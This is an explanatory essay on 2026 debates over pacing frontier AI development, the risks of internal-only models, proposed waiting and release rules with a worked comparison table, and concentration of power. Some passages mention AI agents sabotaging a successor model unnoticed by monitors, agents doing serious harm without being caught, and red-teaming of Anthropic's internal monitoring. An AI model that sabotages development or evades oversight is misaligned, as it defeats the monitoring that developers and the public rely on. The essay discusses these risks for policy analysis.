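In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely. He still wants to slow development, and he proposes legislation covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development.

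Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this is not enough. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the United States' lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

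Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about two factual questions, how long it will take to learn to control far more capable systems and whether China would accept a deal. There is little evidence on either, since nobody has built such systems or seriously tested China's willingness by pausing. They may also disagree about how much danger from AI is worth accepting to avoid falling behind.

### Why an internal model can still be dangerous

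In response to the employees' concerns, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already made a similar argument. Testing a car before sale makes sense because it mainly endangers the people who will use it, but an AI model can attack other computers, or someone can steal its weights, before the developer sells it.

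The break-ins of 2026 support this premise because they happened during the companies' own tests. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, those products had stronger safeguards than the company's own test environment.

Other evidence suggests that weak internal protection extended beyond one test. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR published that result in March, seven months before it reported similar problems at OpenAI.

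In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the stronger conclusion that a company shouldn't use a model for recursive self-improvement if it doesn't trust the model enough to release it. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round, is what worries him most. He compares using an untrusted model this way to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because the dog is too dangerous for the park.

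A company can sometimes make a model safe enough to build its successor without having solved the problems of public release, though Patel assumes otherwise. Suppose a model reliably follows instructions, but a persistent stranger can talk it into helping design a virus. Fifty vetted researchers could perhaps use the model safely if the company logged every session and approved each risky action. Selling it would be dangerous because the company couldn't supervise millions of customers so closely.

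Patel replies that monitors that miss a user building a bioweapon would also miss a group of AI agents sabotaging the next model. The worry is reasonable, but the two monitors detect different things, so one could work better than the other. His practical point is stronger than this general rule, because although companies could protect internal models better than public ones, in 2026 they often protected them less.

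### How far ahead internal models are

Jacob Brinton, writing on the forum LessWrong, also objects to companies using models that the public can't see. He estimates that Anthropic's internal models have been about five points ahead of its public ones on a scale called AECI.

AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanation of the method, describes how it puts models and benchmarks on one scale. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

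expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software chooses the values that best fit all the known results. Models can then be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap. Anthropic uses many internal benchmarks, so its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's public scores.

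METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts public models and internal snapshots on this scale, dating each snapshot from when most Anthropic employees could use it. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton compared the best internal and public models day by day from late February to late September. The gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 when he accounted for the period when Fable was unavailable.

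Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best models had been improving by about 13.6 points a year. If the scale has stayed the same, a five-point lead would equal about four and a half months of progress at that pace. METR estimates that the pace since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast, which would reduce the lead to a little over two months.

The average partly reflects Anthropic's unusual decision to withhold Mythos Preview. About half of Brinton's period came before the launch of Fable 5, and Anthropic was openly withholding Mythos Preview for much of that time. But the count starts only when most employees had access, so it leaves out any earlier use by a smaller team. The index also mostly measures well-defined tasks, so it may not show how much a model helps with open-ended research.

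### What outsiders miss

Secrecy also affects how fast progress appears. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out. METR's estimate of the speedup is still uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a lower estimate of 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

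METR had unusually good access, but it says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions.

A comparison of the public and private versions of one Anthropic report suggests that the missing details matter. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible.

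METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had less reason to suspect this.

These problems are reasons for developers to disclose more, which they can do with or without a public release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes sharing evidence on internal incidents, on whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and on how much AI speeds up the developer's research. Customers couldn't learn most of this by using a released model, though they might notice strange behaviour that a small team of assessors never sees.

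### Three rules for building the next model

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow improvements in capability so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November he proposed a legally required waiting period between training a new model and using it to help develop a more capable one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first and could become much longer.

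Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's voluntary promise to wait 14 days after training each model "that advances the frontier of capabilities". Häggström thinks this is far too short. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations separate today's models from extremely powerful ones, the waits would total only 84 days.

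Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is a larger concession than the 14-day wait, but it applies to one model, and outsiders can't tell how long training would otherwise have taken.

Patel supports Amodei's idea but wants the public to have the model during the wait. Under his amendment, a company couldn't use a model to build its successor until the model had been public for at least 90 days. Companies could take time to build safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for internal AI research only if Fable was also available to the public. Brinton's simpler rule would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research and development.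 He doesn't think this would slow development enough by itself.

A worked case shows the difference. Suppose a company finishes training Model X on day 0 and needs 60 days to prepare it for release. Building the successor would take 180 days with older models, but X doubles the speed of the work. A foreign rival that doesn't follow the rules will have an equally good successor on day 180. If the company has to wait w days before using X, it works at the old speed for w days and at double speed after that:

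day the successor is ready = w + (180 − w) / 2 = 90 + w / 2

Each day of waiting therefore delays the successor by half a day.

| Rule (invented case) | X can help from | Successor ready | Lead over the rival | Successor ready if X is never released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Day 0 | Day 90 | 90 days | Day 90 |
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | Day 14 | Day 97 | 83 days | Day 97 |
| Brinton's rule | Day 60 | Day 120 | 60 days | Day 180 |
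| Amodei's proposal, at 90 days | Day 90 | Day 135 | 45 days | Day 135 |
| Patel's amendment | Day 150 | Day 165 | 15 days | Day 180 |

The last column shows the main disagreement. Amodei's proposal would let a company keep X secret forever and still use it after 90 days, which Patel and Brinton would forbid. If the employees who spoke to Axios are right that some models can never be released safely, Patel and Brinton's rules would also prevent those models from helping to build stronger ones.

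In this case, the company loses most of its lead under Patel's amendment. The actual loss could be larger, because the rival could study X from day 60 and perhaps train its own model on X's answers. If the public version refused to help with AI research, the rival would get less direct help from it but could still train on some of its answers. A rival covered by the same law would also have to wait, so the company's position relative to that rival would change much less.

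Patel expects his rule to reduce the pressure to race, because competitors would know more about each other's best models and none could pull far ahead by using a secret one. This is plausible, but seeing a strong product might also make a competitor hurry.

Another disadvantage of the two release-based rules is that they would give companies a reason to rush their public safeguards. A company that finished them in 30 days instead of 60 would get its successor system 15 days sooner. Under Amodei's proposal, the release date does not affect when research can begin.

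All three rules require someone to decide what counts as using a model for AI research. It isn't obvious, for example, whether the rules cover an engineer who uses X to repair a data-processing program that also prepares training data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) raises the same problem of defining AI-driven self-improvement. Embedded evaluators could check the records, but they would need a usable definition first.

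### Selling results instead of access

According to Mills, some people see another solution, in which the leading companies would keep their most capable models internal and offer customers products built with them for business, science, mathematics and other fields. A customer might receive a proof, a repaired program or a candidate drug without being able to send the model any request they liked.

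This would improve control over use, since a criminal couldn't try thousands of prompts. It would also make distillation harder because competitors would see fewer of the model's answers. Managed security tools such as CodeMender already work partly like this.

Results are safer when they are easier to check. Software can verify a formal mathematical proof, so no one has to trust the model that wrote it. Code is harder to check because ordinary tests may miss a hidden weakness. A drug candidate needs laboratory work and clinical trials. The approach is therefore more convincing for mathematics than for large software projects.

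It also doesn't address how the model behaves inside the company. The Anthropic spokesperson's objection still applies, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice a problem.

Patel fears that companies will move in this direction anyway. Public release requires classifiers, legal work, arrangements with cloud providers and training for tasks such as making slides, none of which a company needs for its own AI research. He thinks the leading company will eventually expect more profit from building superintelligence first than from selling its current model.

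Patel's forecast hasn't come true yet: Anthropic and OpenAI both still release strong models and compete hard for customers. The forecast depends on research becoming so valuable that income from these customers matters less. If that happens, selling results could let a company earn money without giving up its lead. The company would also decide whose problems the model worked on, and could use the most valuable results itself.

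### Marketing and concentrated power

Critics of restriction question both developers' motives and the effects of holding systems back. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists several cynical explanations for the summer's delays. The companies might be trying to keep competitors out, cut their spending before going public, or cope with a shortage of computing power. He also says they may simply be afraid of losing control.

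There is some evidence that the waiting period benefited Anthropic commercially. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced it, according to Parekh. Other news may have affected the price, and the rise doesn't establish why the company acted, but it suggests that promising restraint need not hurt a company with investors.

Developers may also gain from restrictions on others. In July, Techdirt criticised Anthropic for not signing an open letter in defence of open-weight models. OpenAI and Google had not signed at first either, but did so within days. Anthropic sells only hosted models, so limits on open weights would help its business. They would also serve its stated safety aims, so it is hard to establish its motive from the missing signature alone.

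Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. METR's redacted report supports the claim about transparency. The argument doesn't depend on companies' motives, because even a company that sincerely fears its model gains power if it is one of very few that can use it.

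Parekh's *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (2026) illustrates the gap between insiders and ordinary users with a research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. That many tokens would cost about $1,250 at list prices for the best public models. Someone using a $200 monthly plan to its limit would get about 3 million tokens in the same time.

The difference is large for an individual but not for a business, which could easily spend $1,250. But the business couldn't buy the unreleased model, so in this example exclusive access mattered more than the amount of computing. It would matter even more if the model helped its owner build the next one, because the advantage could then grow with each generation.

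Wider access would spread some of the developer's power. Publishing the weights would spread it furthest, but the developer couldn't take them back. With a hosted release, the developer would still decide who had access and on what terms. Whether people find that acceptable depends mainly on whether they think irreversible misuse or concentrated private power is the greater danger. Better evidence about attacks and about companies' internal use of their models could change their minds.
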